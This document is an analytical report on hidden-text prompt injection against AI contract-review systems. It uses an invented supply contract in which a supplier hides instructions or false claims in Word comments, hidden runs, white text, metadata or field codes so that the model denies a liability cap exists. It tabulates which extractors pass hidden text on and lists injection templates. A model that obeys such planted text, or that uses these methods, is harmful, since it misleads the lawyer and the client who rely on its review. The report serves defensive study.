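# Hidden comments, metadata and text in Word files that make language models ignore legal provisions

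## How a contract in a Word file reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, such as a question and a document, and generates a continuation, such as an answer. Lawyers now use software built on these models to read contracts. The other side often sends the contract as a Word file, which can hold text that does not appear on the page, for example in comments or in property fields such as title and keywords. Some of the software that prepares the file for the model extracts this text too, so whoever drafts the file can give the model text that the lawyer does not see.

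Hidden text can contain an instruction to the model, for instance to leave a clause out of its answer, or a false claim, for instance that the contract has no such clause. Both are meant to give the lawyer a mistaken belief about the contract.

### What the software does with a contract

*CUAD* (2021), a public set of 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses, describes contract review as reading a contract thoroughly to understand the rights and obligations of whoever signs it and assess their impact. A contract review system is software that uses a language model for part of this work. The model reads the contract and answers questions about it or proposes edits.

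*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of the task. It gave 19 models the full text of 102 of the CUAD contracts, one contract at a time, with a question about one of 41 types of clause. The model had to copy out the sentences that answered the question or, if it found none, reply "no related clause". About 70% of the 4,128 contract-question pairs had no matching clause. That reply is therefore the usual answer in this kind of work, and a lawyer who receives it has no particular reason to be suspicious.

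Commercial products build on the same step. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, announced Microsoft's Legal Agent, which works inside the word processor and can review changes made by the counterparty (the other side to the contract, which here supplies the file). According to Microsoft's *Legal Agent* documentation, the agent's outputs are advisory only and its answers carry citations. Citations help most when the agent finds a clause, because the lawyer can follow them to the text, whereas an answer that a clause is missing may have nothing to cite.

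Lawyers use AI widely. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported using it at least once a week. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases the figure in its title on more than 700 respondents. For contract review, LegalOn's *The 2026 State of AI for In-House Legal* reports that 52% of in-house teams are using or evaluating AI, but LegalOn sells AI contract-review software, and "evaluating" may cover a wide range of activity. These figures do not show how often lawyers upload the other side's draft. Writing about litigation in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, Smith (2026) thinks the solicitor on the other side is most likely to run a third party's document through AI.

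A chatbot that fetches a web page to answer a question can switch to another page if the first looks suspicious, but a contract review system has to read the contract it is given. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who all work for the contract review vendor Ivo AI, point out in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* that the untrusted text is itself the task input, and that the contract's author may have an interest in what the review finds. Contracts are also full of legitimate commands. The parties "shall" do one thing "notwithstanding" another, and some clauses may properly address an AI reviewer, so a filter that removed every command would remove much of the contract.

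### A supply contract with a liability cap

We use one invented example throughout. A manufacturer is about to buy components, and the supplier sends a draft contract as a Word file. Clause 14 caps the supplier's liability for any breach at the price paid over the previous twelve months. The buyer's lawyer uploads the file to a contract review system and asks whether the contract caps the supplier's liability. The correct answer is yes, but the file also contains text, outside the lawyer's normal view, that is meant to make the system's language model answer no.

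The supplier can guess that a competent buyer will ask whether the contract caps liability, because this is a standard review question. Heimann and colleagues include it in their tests, alongside questions about audit rights, indemnities and insurance.

Clause 14 stays in the visible contract, in ordinary type, and anyone who turns to the right page can read the cap. The hidden text does its damage when the buyer decides to sign, by changing what the buyer believes the contract says. The buyer may then accept a price it would otherwise have contested, or decide against insurance, and discover the cap only after a faulty batch has caused a loss many times larger. Whether a court would hold the buyer to the cap after such conduct is a separate legal question.

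A lawyer who later found clause 14 would also have good reason to blame the wrong "no" on an ordinary software error before suspecting the supplier, because models miss clauses even when nobody has tampered with the file. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran four models three times over all 510 CUAD contracts, with no attack, and counted how often each model reported a clause as absent when it was present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clauses, Qwen3-32B 10.8%, GPT-5.2 11.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 18.0%. These are averages over every type of clause, not rates for liability caps, and newer models may do better.

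### Why the model has no firm boundary

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which ensures that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

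*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formally describes how an application joins its developer's trusted instructions, *s*, and untrusted content, *u*, into a single sequence, *s*‖*u*. Here, *u* includes the contract. One shared function then converts every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the model computes its output from the sequence of embeddings. After this conversion, no tag or fixed feature of the architecture marks whether a token came from *s* or *u*.

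In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that a model will read, to override or redirect the user's request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They found that instructions on a web page could influence the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the user could not see them. They also described the model as an easily manipulated layer between users and information, which an attacker could use to produce wrong summaries of other parties' documents. They expected the risk to grow where the answer is hard to verify, and their example, large documents, would cover a long supply contract.

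NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a third party carries out an indirect injection and that in many cases the attack harms the primary user, the person asking the model. In the example, the buyer gets a misleading answer from their own tool.

Developers try to separate the document from the instructions by wrapping it in markers, labelling it as reference material, and training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. Providers told Smith that their platforms treat uploads as untrusted, but accepted that no system can certify a document as free of injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

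There is some evidence that labels fall short because the style of a text can outweigh its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to recognise the label around a piece of text, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. They then took text written in the style of a model's reasoning and labelled it as user input. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifier still gave that text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user input.

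Not every injection works. In another test by Ye and colleagues, models summarised a web page containing a forged user command. All but one model followed the command in 2% of runs or fewer, and the exception followed it in 26%. Success rose to between 56% and 70% only when the researchers added forged reasoning. The missing boundary makes injection possible, but experiments are needed to show how often a given text succeeds against a given model.

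David C recommends limiting what a model can do while it handles a stranger's text, so that a successful injection cannot make the model send emails or open files. This common precaution is sensible for an assistant with access to tools, but it helps less in contract review, where the harm is a wrong answer and the model can give one without any tools.

### From the file to the lawyer

A .docx file is a ZIP archive, a compressed bundle of smaller files. Most of these are written in XML, a markup language that surrounds text with descriptive tags. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), one part holds the main text, and others hold headers and footers, comments, footnotes, styles and metadata, which is information about the document such as its title and author. A channel is any place in the file that can hold text. The specification for the Office formats runs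 to more than 5,000 pages, which leaves a lot of room for programs to read the same file differently.

When the buyer's lawyer opens the draft, Word assembles these parts and displays a page. The human view is what Word shows in its default view, when the reader hasn't revealed hidden text or inspected the XML. The model usually gets its text from an extractor, a program that opens the archive and turns the file into text. The extractor's code determines which parts it reads, whether it applies the file's display rules, and in what order it puts the results. The model receives this text with the lawyer's question and produces an answer, which the lawyer reads.

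Li writes *E*(*f*) for the text that an application extracts from a file *f*, and *H*<sub>R</sub>(*f*) for what a person sees when an Office program *R* displays the file. The subscript is needed because programs such as Word and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Any difference between *E*(*f*) and *H*<sub>R</sub>(*f*) is an extraction divergence. The extractor may pass on words that Word does not show, or drop words that it does. In the running example, the buyer's lawyer sees a contract that includes clause 14, and the model receives that same contract plus some text from the supplier.

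The model still receives the clause containing the correct answer, so the attack succeeds only if the hidden text makes the model ignore or discount that clause.

Some products instead convert pages into images for a model that can interpret pictures. Text that Word never displays should not reach the model this way, provided the images match what a human reader sees. However, Li finds that text extraction is the dominant approach, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Outsiders often cannot tell which method a product uses, because chat assistant vendors do not document the extraction step in the ingestion path, the sequence of steps from uploaded file to model input.

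### What the counterparty controls

The threat model, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do, follows Li. The counterparty controls only the content and structure of the file. It does not break into any system, and it cannot alter the extractor, the model, the vendor's standing instructions or the lawyer's question. The file is valid, uses only standard features of the format and opens normally in Word.

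The supplier must work through someone else's software and may not know which product the buyer has. Li found that some attacks carry over from one common extractor to another, while others are more reliable when the attacker can predict how the target reads the file. But the supplier needs no access to the buyer's systems, because sending a draft is a normal part of the deal. Smith notes that a solicitor could also pass on a document from a client or third party without knowing that it contains an injection.

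According to Li, the harm comes from a decision based on a reading the human reviewer never saw. Li expects the risk to be greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. Law firms often divide work this way. A junior lawyer may open the draft, find nothing odd and upload it, and a partner may then advise the client from the summary.

For the attack on clause 14 to succeed, five things must all hold:

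1. The file stores the supplier's text, and the text is still there when the buyer receives it.
2. Word does not show the text to the buyer's lawyer in its default view.
3. The extractor in the buyer's product passes the text to the model.
4. The model acts on the text and answers that there is no cap, although clause 14 is also in its input.
5. Nothing catches the problem. No guard (a classifier that screens text for prompt injection before the main model reads it) stops the file, and no person checks the answer against the contract.

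The chance of success is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier links have held, so it can be no higher than the chance at the weakest link. No known study follows a Word comment or metadata field through to a missed clause, and results for one part of the chain do not necessarily apply to the rest. For example, Heimann and colleagues insert instructions into the text of contracts and measure whether guards notice them, which bears on the fifth link, but they do not study text hidden from the file's reader. Li studies such hidden text, but in attacks that contain no instructions.

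## Where a Word file holds text that a reader does not see

The attack on clause 14 can begin only if the file stores the supplier's text and Word hides it from the lawyer. Both conditions are easy to meet. The Library of Congress notes in *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5* that word-processing formats typically store much about how people wrote and reviewed a document, including tracked changes and comment threads. Negotiating parties rely on this record, so a lawyer has no reason to find its presence suspicious.

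### How the file divides its text

In a typical .docx archive, the word folder contains the main text, in a part named document.xml, and the docProps folder contains properties of the whole document. *Walkthrough* (Ehrli, 2006), Microsoft's early introduction to the format, explains that relationship records connect the parts, and that the file stays valid whatever the parts are called as long as these records are correct. A file can therefore open normally even if a part has an unfamiliar name. The format also allows extra parts. According to the Library of Congress, a producer could add a detailed metadata record without affecting the main content. Any list of the places where a Word file can hold unseen text is therefore likely to be incomplete.

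Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document* calls each region of text a "story". A valid file needs only the main story, but it may also have separate stories for comments, headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes and text boxes. Paragraphs consist of runs, and a run is a stretch of text with the same formatting. Formatting can hide a run on the page while its words stay in the file.

These are the main channels in a contract file:

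| Channel | Where the file stores it | Ordinary purpose | When Word shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Comments part | Questions and explanations during review | Beside the page by default, but not in the No Markup or Original view |
| Resolved comment | Comments part | Record of a finished discussion | In the list of all comments |
| Tracked insertion | The story it changes, usually the main text | Proposing new wording | In every view except Original |
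| Tracked deletion | The story it changes, usually the main text | Proposing to remove wording | Struck through in All Markup, as ordinary text in Original |
| Text marked hidden | Any story, with a formatting property on the run | Keeping notes or optional wording off the page | When the reader turns on formatting symbols |
| Text in the page's colour | Any story, with a colour setting on the run | White lettering on a dark background | On the page, but indistinguishable from it |
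| Core properties | docProps/core.xml | Title, author, subject and keywords, for filing and search | In the Properties dialog |
| Custom properties | docProps/custom.xml | An organisation's own labels, such as a matter number | On the Custom tab of the Properties dialog |
| Custom XML | A separate data part | Data for forms and templates | Only where a control on the page displays it |
| Field codes | The story that contains the field | Generating page numbers, contents tables and cross-references | Word shows the result, and the code only on request |
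| Document variables | Settings part | Values that templates and macros reuse | Only where a field displays them |
| Image alternative text | The markup for the image | Describing a picture to someone who cannot see it | In a separate pane, not on the page |
| Header or footer that no page uses | A header or footer part | Often a leftover from a template or earlier draft | On no page |

A model may not receive this text, because an extractor may never open the comments part or the settings part. Only separate tests can establish which of these locations the common extractors read.

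### Text that depends on the reader's view

Word shows open comments to the right of the page by default, according to Microsoft's *Modern Comments in Word*. If one beside clause 14 claimed that the parties had dropped the cap, a buyer's lawyer who saw it could object at once. Once somebody resolves a comment, the default view stops showing it, and Microsoft's *Using Modern comments in Word* explains that the reader must open the list of all comments to find it. People often resolve comments during negotiation, so a draft that has been through several rounds may contain many resolved comments.

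Even an open comment may not show everything it contains. The comment box in current versions of Word does not support tables, shapes or fields. If a comment from an earlier version contains one, the reader may need to open the Reviewing Pane, a separate list of changes and comments, to see it. Word does put a notice on the comment that content is missing.

Tracked changes have more views. Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* describes four:

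- All Markup shows insertions and deletions in colour.
- Simple Markup shows the revised text, with a red line in the margin to indicate a change.
- No Markup shows the revised text with no sign that anything has changed.
- Original shows the text as it stood before the changes.

None of these settings removes anything from the file. A deleted sentence stays there until someone accepts the deletion.

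Suppose the supplier's draft contains a tracked deletion of a sentence stating that the supplier's liability is unlimited. In Word's Simple Markup view, the buyer's lawyer sees clause 14 with its liability cap and a red line in the margin. The deleted sentence is still in the file, and a plain-text copy may keep it but lose the strikethrough that shows it was deleted.

The supplier has little control over whether a recipient sees the markup in a file. In a 2016 thread on Microsoft's support forum, *How to Change "Simple Markup" Default to "All Markup" in Reviewing/Track Changes*, an editor complained that files saved in All Markup opened in Simple Markup for recipients, who then missed edits. An experienced user replied that the recipient's copy of Word controls the display mode. A sender also cannot hide particular types of markup in advance, because according to Microsoft they reappear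 whenever anyone opens the document.

What a reader sees also depends on the program. Comment views differ between Word for Windows, Word for Mac and Word for the web. In Li's example, a paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". One program may place the box between "is" and "valid", while another may put it elsewhere, so two colleagues could read opposite statements in the same file even though it contains no hidden text.

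### Text that formatting hides

Word has an ordinary font setting that hides text in normal display. The file format standard, reproduced in Microsoft's *Vanish Class*, lets programs offer a way to reveal this text. Word shows it with a dotted underline when the reader turns on formatting symbols, according to *WordsProcessing add support for hidden text*, a feature request to the software vendor Telerik. A lawyer who usually works with those symbols on would probably notice a hidden sentence.

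A run can also inherit the hidden setting from a style. The setting may then be in the file's styles part, where a program that looks only at the run would miss it. The standard has a related setting, described in docx4java's *webHidden (Web Hidden Text)*, that hides text only in a web page view, so it would not hide anything from a lawyer reading the contract in Word's default paginated view.

Text in the page's colour has no mark that identifies it as hidden. Li counts a run of text as invisible when its font colour matches the page background, so white text counts as invisible on a white page but not on a dark one. Software therefore has to determine both colours to detect hidden text of this kind. Microsoft warns in *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents presentations or workbooks* that Word's Document Inspector, a tool for finding hidden data, cannot detect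 white text on a white background.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists other ways to hide text from a reader, including tiny lettering, text behind an image and text beyond the edge of the page. Its examples and tests use PDFs and web pages rather than Word files, but Murray expects similar ideas to apply to other formats. The boundary between visible and invisible text is also not sharp. Murray found that software that reads text from images could sometimes make out lettering too faint for human eyes.

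Hidden text alone is not evidence of an attack. Li searched 1,000 Word files from a public research corpus and national open-data portals and found hidden text in 71 of them. The files were not a sample of contracts, and the rate in negotiated drafts may be quite different. If it were similar, about seven of every hundred drafts a firm received would contain hidden text, presumably most of it there for ordinary reasons. Li's count excludes custom XML and field codes, so it does not show how often they contain text that would surprise a reader.

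### Text that never appears on a page

Text in a property field is better hidden than text in a resolved comment because no view of the page displays it. To see it, a lawyer has to open the Properties dialog, which has separate tabs for summary information, statistics and custom properties. Few people probably do this when they review a contract, since the dialog normally contains nothing about the deal.

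The parts that hold properties also look unremarkable. The Library of Congress reports that the core properties part is usually present, and that files created by Microsoft's programs always include a second part with details such as the page count and the template. A reader would have to open the properties dialog and read the keywords field to notice an out-of-place sentence about liability there.

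Custom XML is harder to reach. Ehrli describes it as data that a document can link to content controls, which are regions of the page that display or collect a value. A template could use this to insert a party's name wherever it belongs in a contract. The reader sees what a control displays, but Microsoft notes that a document can also contain custom XML that is not visible in it. Document variables can also be invisible, because a template or macro stores the value in the settings part and it appears on the page only if a field inserts it.

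Word normally shows the result of a field code and hides the code itself. For example, a file with an automatic table of contents also contains the code that Word uses to regenerate the table. A lawyer can set Word to display field codes, but a contract full of them is hard to read, and there is rarely a reason to display them during a legal review.

Alternative text describes an image for people who cannot see it, so whether it is hidden depends partly on who is reading. A lawyer who uses a screen reader may hear it read aloud, but a sighted colleague is unlikely to come across it. Li classes it as invisible because the default view omits it, but acknowledges that other parts of Office may show it.

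Headers and footers are usually visible. Li found footers with text in 56% of the sampled Word files and headers with text in 24%. Li counts a header or footer as visible only if the main text refers to it. Without that reference, it stays in the archive but does not appear on any page. Someone who unpacked the file and found such a header might reasonably assume it was the one they had just read in Word.

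The attack's chance of success therefore depends partly on where the supplier puts the false statement. A statement in an open comment works only if the buyer's lawyer has hidden comments or ignores them. The same statement in a custom property remains unseen under every display setting, but it may be less likely to reach the model, because an extractor built to collect a contract's text has little need for the property fields.

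### Why reviewers miss it

No known study measures how often lawyers overlook text in these channels, and the evidence about their habits is mostly indirect.

A lawyer who reads the contract on paper or as a PDF may not see the comments. Microsoft explains how to print a document without tracked changes and comments, and according to Telerik's feature request, hidden text does not carry over into a PDF. These sources do not cover how many lawyers read a printout and then upload the original .docx file to a contract review system.

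If the lawyer uploaded the PDF instead of the Word file, the model would not receive whatever the conversion had removed. Text in the page's colour would probably survive, since Murray's examples show that PDFs can contain it too.

Other readers work in Word but turn the markup off. Croonquist's *How to Hide Comments in Word (Step-by-Step)*, a tutorial updated in July 2026, calls comments "extremely distracting" and explains how to collapse or hide them. Together with the editor's complaint from 2016, this shows that some Word users read documents without seeing all the markup. Neither source is specifically about lawyers, who may be more careful with a counterparty's draft because they often need to review the tracked changes.

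Lawyers use comparison software to find changes between drafts, but it might miss hidden text for two reasons. A program that compares only the main text would not report a change to a comment, a header or a property field. The software also reports only differences, so in later rounds it would not flag text that the supplier put in the first draft and left unchanged. Both reasons are inferences from the file format, not findings about any product. It is unknown how many comparison products check only the main text, either always or by default.

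The advice lawyers get about hidden data concerns the documents they send. Savadra, writing for lawyers on the website Attorney at Work, recommends cleaning a contract before sending it so that the other side does not see earlier edits and comments. Microsoft advises users to remove personal and confidential information before they share a document, especially with people outside their organisation. Both recommendations protect the sender from revealing information, but a supplier's hidden text aimed at the buyer's model puts the recipient at risk.

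Firms that clean outgoing files presumably leave incoming files alone, because cleaning a draft on arrival could delete the supplier's legitimate comments and tracked changes, which the buyer's lawyer needs to read. It might also remove headers and footers. If the firm cleans the draft only when it sends back its own changes, it may delete the supplier's hidden text without anyone having read it, and after the model has answered the question about clause 14.

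A further problem arises when one person inspects the file and another relies on the model's answer. Li cites résumé screening as an existing case, where applicants hide text that only the screening software reads, but did not measure how much this separation matters. The separation could grow if a firm adds the supplier's draft to a searchable document store, since hidden text in the draft may then affect answers for colleagues working on other matters.

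## Which hidden text extraction software passes to the model

Text that Word hides from the buyer's lawyer can affect the model only if an extractor copies it into the model's input. This is the third step in the attack on clause 14. Li tested common extractors on specially made Word files, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separately in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*. Every extractor passed on at least one kind of text that Word does not display. The evidence is strong for text marked hidden in the body of a document, but neither study reports results for Word comments or property fields.

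### Finding out what an extractor reads

Li tested ten open-source extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, selected for their downloads, popularity with developers, use as default document loaders and corporate backing. Six of the ten read Word files: python-docx, Unstructured, Docling, docx2python, Microsoft's markitdown and Apache Tika.

Li first examined source code to list what the underlying libraries could read. An ordinary code search misses most of these elements and attributes, because many of the libraries declare an XML element's name in one place and read the element elsewhere, through a property that doesn't include that name. Li's analysis collected the declarations, recorded which elements can contain which others, and followed these links to find everything the libraries could read. It found 122 elements and 58 attributes for python-docx. For python-pptx, a PowerPoint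 library, it found 179 elements, compared with two in a conventional search.

A library may read an element without outputting its text, so such a list shows only what could reach a model. Li therefore made marker documents with a unique string in each of many locations that can hold text, ran every extractor on them through its default interface, and searched the output for the strings. Li also dumped the raw text of every part of each file, which confirmed that the missing strings were in the files. Li classed each location as visible or invisible according to the human view.

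### Results for Word files

Between them, the six extractors passed on text from four invisible Word channels and dropped text from eight visible ones. The table lists these counts alongside results from Liu and colleagues, who tested eight constructions for which at least one extractor's output differs from what Word displays. The two studies checked different locations, so an extractor's two scores for hidden text may differ.

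| Extractor | Invisible channels passed on (Li) | Visible channels dropped (Li) | Constructions passed on, of eight (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Unstructured | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 | Not tested |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Apache Tika | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| docx2txt | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |
| pandoc | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |
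| textutil | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |
| LibreOffice | Not tested | Not tested | 1 |

Python-docx and Unstructured pass on the least hidden text, largely because they read little of the file. Each drops six visible channels, including headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and content controls. Tika drops only one visible channel but passes on more invisible ones than any other extractor Li tested. A vendor that switches to a more thorough extractor so that its model misses fewer real clauses may therefore also give the supplier more places to hide text.

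The dropped channels can make a model miss a provision even in a file with no hidden text. Besides the five just listed, Li names endnotes and tracked insertions as visible content that some Word extractors drop. Suppose the supplier leaves the liability cap out of the first draft and adds it in the second round as clause 14, in a tracked insertion. The buyer's lawyer sees the new clause in colour. If the buyer's extractor drops tracked insertions, the model receives a contract without a cap, and its answer of "no" is correct for that text.

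That could also happen by accident. In Li's sample of ordinary Word files, more than half had text in a footer, 13% had a footnote and 12% had a text box. Most footers probably hold page numbers and file references, which can be lost without harm. Losing a footnote that qualifies a warranty could do harm, and the lawyer cannot tell from the answer alone that anything is missing.

### Which invisible channels get through

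Li gives the number of invisible Word channels that extractors passed on but does not list them, though the examples make two fairly clear. One is text marked hidden, which must be the only invisible channel python-docx passed on, because its output included a run marked hidden. The other is image alternative text, which Liu and colleagues also found in the output of markitdown and pandoc.

The remaining two may be custom XML and field codes. Li leaves both out of the count of ordinary files, saying they carry only template or metadata text. They would bring the total to four, but Li does not say that any extractor emitted them from a Word file.

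Comments are harder to classify. Word shows an open comment beside the page by default, so under Li's labelling it would probably count as visible, and an extractor that ignored it would be dropping visible content. Li treats cell comments in Excel as an invisible channel that extractors can expose, but that result does not carry over to Word, because Excel files store and display comments differently and extractors run different code on them.

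The only hint about property fields comes from the docx2python project description that Li cites, which lists properties among the things the program extracts. But a program can return the title and keywords as separate data without adding them to the document's text, and Li does not report whether docx2python adds them to the text by default. A product could also add a file's title to the model's input regardless of what its extractor does, for example to label the document.

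There is little published evidence that any common extractor would pass the model a false statement that a supplier puts in the keywords field. If the supplier put the same statement in a run marked hidden, all nine Word extractors that Liu and colleagues tested would pass it on.

### Text in the body travels furthest

Liu and colleagues had a language model go through the Office specification and propose constructions that might make an extractor output different text from what Office displays. This produced 639 candidates. They kept a candidate only if a screenshot of the open file showed the harmless text without the false text, and at least one extractor output the false text. After they removed duplicates and cases outside their scope, 21 constructions remained, eight of them in Word.

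| Word construction | Extractors that passed it on, of nine |
|---|---|
| Text marked hidden | 9 |
| Outdated text stored in a control that displays linked data | 6 |
| Text box positioned off the page | 6 |
| Fallback content meant for older programs | 3 |
| Content that requires a feature Word does not support | 2 |
| Image alternative text | 2 |
| Address behind a link | 2 |
| Description attached to a table | 1 |

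The researchers tested each construction in ten documents made from excerpts of financial reports, and each extractor handled a given construction the same way in all ten. At least six of the nine extractors pass on the false text when it is ordinary text in the main content, but at most three do when it is in an attribute, a link target or an alternative branch of the markup.

Comments and property fields also lie outside the main content, so the pattern suggests that some extractors will include them and others won't. This is only an analogy, and an extractor could easily read comments if its developers wanted it to, because a comment holds ordinary paragraphs in its own part of the file.

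A content control can display a value from a custom XML part while the main text keeps an older copy of it. Word refreshes the display from the linked data, but six extractors emitted the older copy (second row of the table). Custom XML can therefore help to create an extraction divergence even when no extractor reads it, because the lawyer sees the value in the custom XML while the false value remains in the main text.

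Liu and colleagues left out white text on a white background, because Word does draw it on the page. The evidence that extractors pass it on comes from Li, who included white text in a further set of test files. For every file in that set, markitdown's output differed from what a human reader sees, as one would expect of a program that copies words and ignores colour.

In an earlier study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 techniques on five popular document loaders, the components that read files into a searchable store for a language model. They reported success in 74.4% of 357 scenarios, but that figure combines Word files, PDFs and web pages, so it is not a success rate for Word contracts. Liu and colleagues count six of the techniques as applicable to .docx files.

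Some of the techniques add text that a reader cannot see. Others change the characters but leave the page looking much the same, for example by replacing letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet. If a supplier did this to clause 14, the clause would look normal to the lawyer, but the model would receive the altered text. A current model might still understand it.

The study's code repository, pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, has an entry for hiding text in metadata, but marks it as a placeholder that does not yet work for any of the three formats. The toolkit therefore does not supply the missing evidence on property fields.

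### The extractor's name is not enough

A buyer who knows which extractor a vendor's contract review system uses may still not know which hidden text reaches the model, because the same program's output can vary with its version and settings. Liu and colleagues found that pandoc 3.8.3 missed an off-page text box in every test file, while version 3.10 included it in every one. Pandoc also dropped the address behind a link when set to output plain text, but kept it when set to output Markdown, a lightly formatted text that language-model applications often use.

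According to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude application reads Word files with pandoc, through a document skill that Anthropic publishes. The skill specifies pandoc but not which version. An update by the vendor could therefore change which hidden text reaches the model without any change visible to the lawyer.

Many applications rely on the same few programs to extract text from Word files. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues traced the default file-reading code of sixteen popular open-source projects for building AI applications. For Word files, six used python-docx, four used markitdown, and four used docx2txt, including the widely used toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex. None of the sixteen is a contract review product, but a vendor could build one on any of them. The survey covered only source code, and an application may change the extracted text before the model sees it.

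Some AI agents have no fixed extractor and choose their tools as they work. In Li's trials, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked the Word file and inspected its parts. An agent that does this can reach comments and property fields even if common extractors skip them. It may also be more likely to notice that a passage is hidden, because it can see the formatting.

### Hidden fragments that change a visible word

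Word often splits a single word between two runs while people edit a document, so extractors have to join neighbouring runs to keep words intact. Li stored "unauthorized" as two runs, "un" and "authorized", and all six Word extractors joined them without a gap.

This useful behaviour becomes a problem when one of the runs is hidden. If "un" is marked hidden, the lawyer reads "authorized" but the extractor outputs "unauthorized". Li points out that a filter checking the extracted text would find only a normal dictionary word. The split is not a warning sign either, because nearly every Word document contains words divided this way.

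A separate hidden sentence leaves clause 14 intact in the model's input, but a hidden fragment joined to the clause changes its wording, so the model never receives the original.

Provisions whose meaning depends on one word are more vulnerable to a hidden prefix than clause 14 is. For example, Word could show a licence as "exclusive" while an extractor outputs "nonexclusive". In clause 14, a hidden prefix could turn "limited" into "unlimited", but the amount of the cap would still follow in the same sentence and contradict it.

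A recipient could search incoming drafts for hidden runs, but it is uncertain how many harmless hits this would produce. Li found hidden text in 7% of ordinary files. Liu and colleagues used a different rule on another public collection and found runs marked hidden in fewer than 2% of 2,000 Word files.

### Tools that read comments on purpose

The gap in the extractor studies matters less for products designed to read comments. A lawyer who receives a draft with dozens of comments may well want a summary of them.

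GC AI's *How to Have AI Review a Word Document for Legal Work* describes two ways to review comments and tracked changes with the company's Word add-in. The Comment Compiler function summarises all the comments and tracked changes in a document by issue or section. GC AI presents it mainly as a way to collect remarks from several rounds of internal review. For drafts from the other side, the company suggests a prompt that asks the tool to review the customer's changes and comments and recommend which changes to accept. GC AI says that more than 1,600 legal departments use its products, but does not say how many use these functions.

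With a tool like this, the supplier does not have to guess whether the extractor reads comments. A comment beside clause 14 claiming that the parties have agreed to remove the cap would be part of what the lawyer asked the tool to assess. Microsoft's Legal Agent reviews a counterparty's changes, so it must also read at least the tracked changes.

Open comments are a poor place to hide text, since a lawyer who asks for a summary of the comments knows they exist and can read them. Resolved comments are a greater concern because Word hides them by default but keeps them in the file. GC AI says its summary covers "all comments" but does not mention resolved ones. If the add-in includes them, the summary could be based partly on text that is no longer on the screen.

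The summary may also reach people who never open the Word file, since GC AI suggests copying it straight into a deal memo or an email to the business team. The vendor says the summary keeps the reviewer's context with each issue, which could help a reader notice that a claim about the cap came from the supplier. That would depend on whether the summary presents the claim as the supplier's position or as an agreed fact.

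Hidden text can also move between documents. Willison (2026) relays a security disclosure that hidden instructions in one document could end up in another that Microsoft's Copilot helped to produce. In a negotiation, the supplier's hidden instructions could then appear in a draft that the buyer's own side had written, and someone who checked only files from outside would miss them.

GC AI does not describe a similar function for property fields, and a lawyer trying to understand a deal has little reason to ask for a summary of a file's keywords.

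## Experiments on whether hidden text changes a model's answer

Once an extractor has copied the supplier's text, the model receives it along with clause 14 and the lawyer's question. The attack works if the model answers that the contract has no cap. Experiments from 2026 show that current models repeat false statements from hidden text when nothing else in the document contradicts them. Results for hidden instructions vary widely between models. None of these experiments used a contract in which a visible clause contradicts the hidden text, so they do not show how often the attack on clause 14 would succeed.

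### Ways to neutralise a clause

Heimann and colleagues classify the text that a counterparty might insert according to its intended effect on the review. Nine of their twelve templates give the model an instruction. The other three are scope claims, which give no instruction but state that a matter is already settled or lies outside the review.

| Intended effect on the clause | What the inserted text does | Kind |
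|---|---|---|
| Omitted from the output | Tells the model to leave the subject out of its answer | Instruction |
| Reported as absent | Tells the model to record that the contract has no such clause | Instruction |
| Replaced by another source | Tells the model to cite one passage only | Instruction |
| Left undetermined | Tells the model to record no finding | Instruction |
| Not analysed | Tells the model to return the result of a supposed earlier check | Instruction |
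| Treated as settled | States that lawyers have already dealt with the subject, or that its terms are in another document | Scope claim |

The templates also differ in style. Some are blunt orders to disregard everything before them, while others imitate a system message, an operative clause or a leftover drafting note. Heimann and colleagues point out that the fake drafting note offers deniability because it looks the same as a genuine one.

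Suppose the supplier's hidden text tells the model to report that the contract has no liability cap. If the model obeys, the buyer's lawyer sees the answer "no" and has no reason to check the contract. Telling the model to record no finding would be riskier for the supplier, because a blank answer could prompt someone to check.

Suppose the hidden text states instead that the liability terms are in a separate side letter and fall outside this contract. A model that relies on this might answer that the contract does not deal with liability. Or it might report clause 14 and mention the side letter, and the lawyer would then learn about the cap and about a document that nobody has sent. Asking the supplier about the missing letter could then expose the hidden text.

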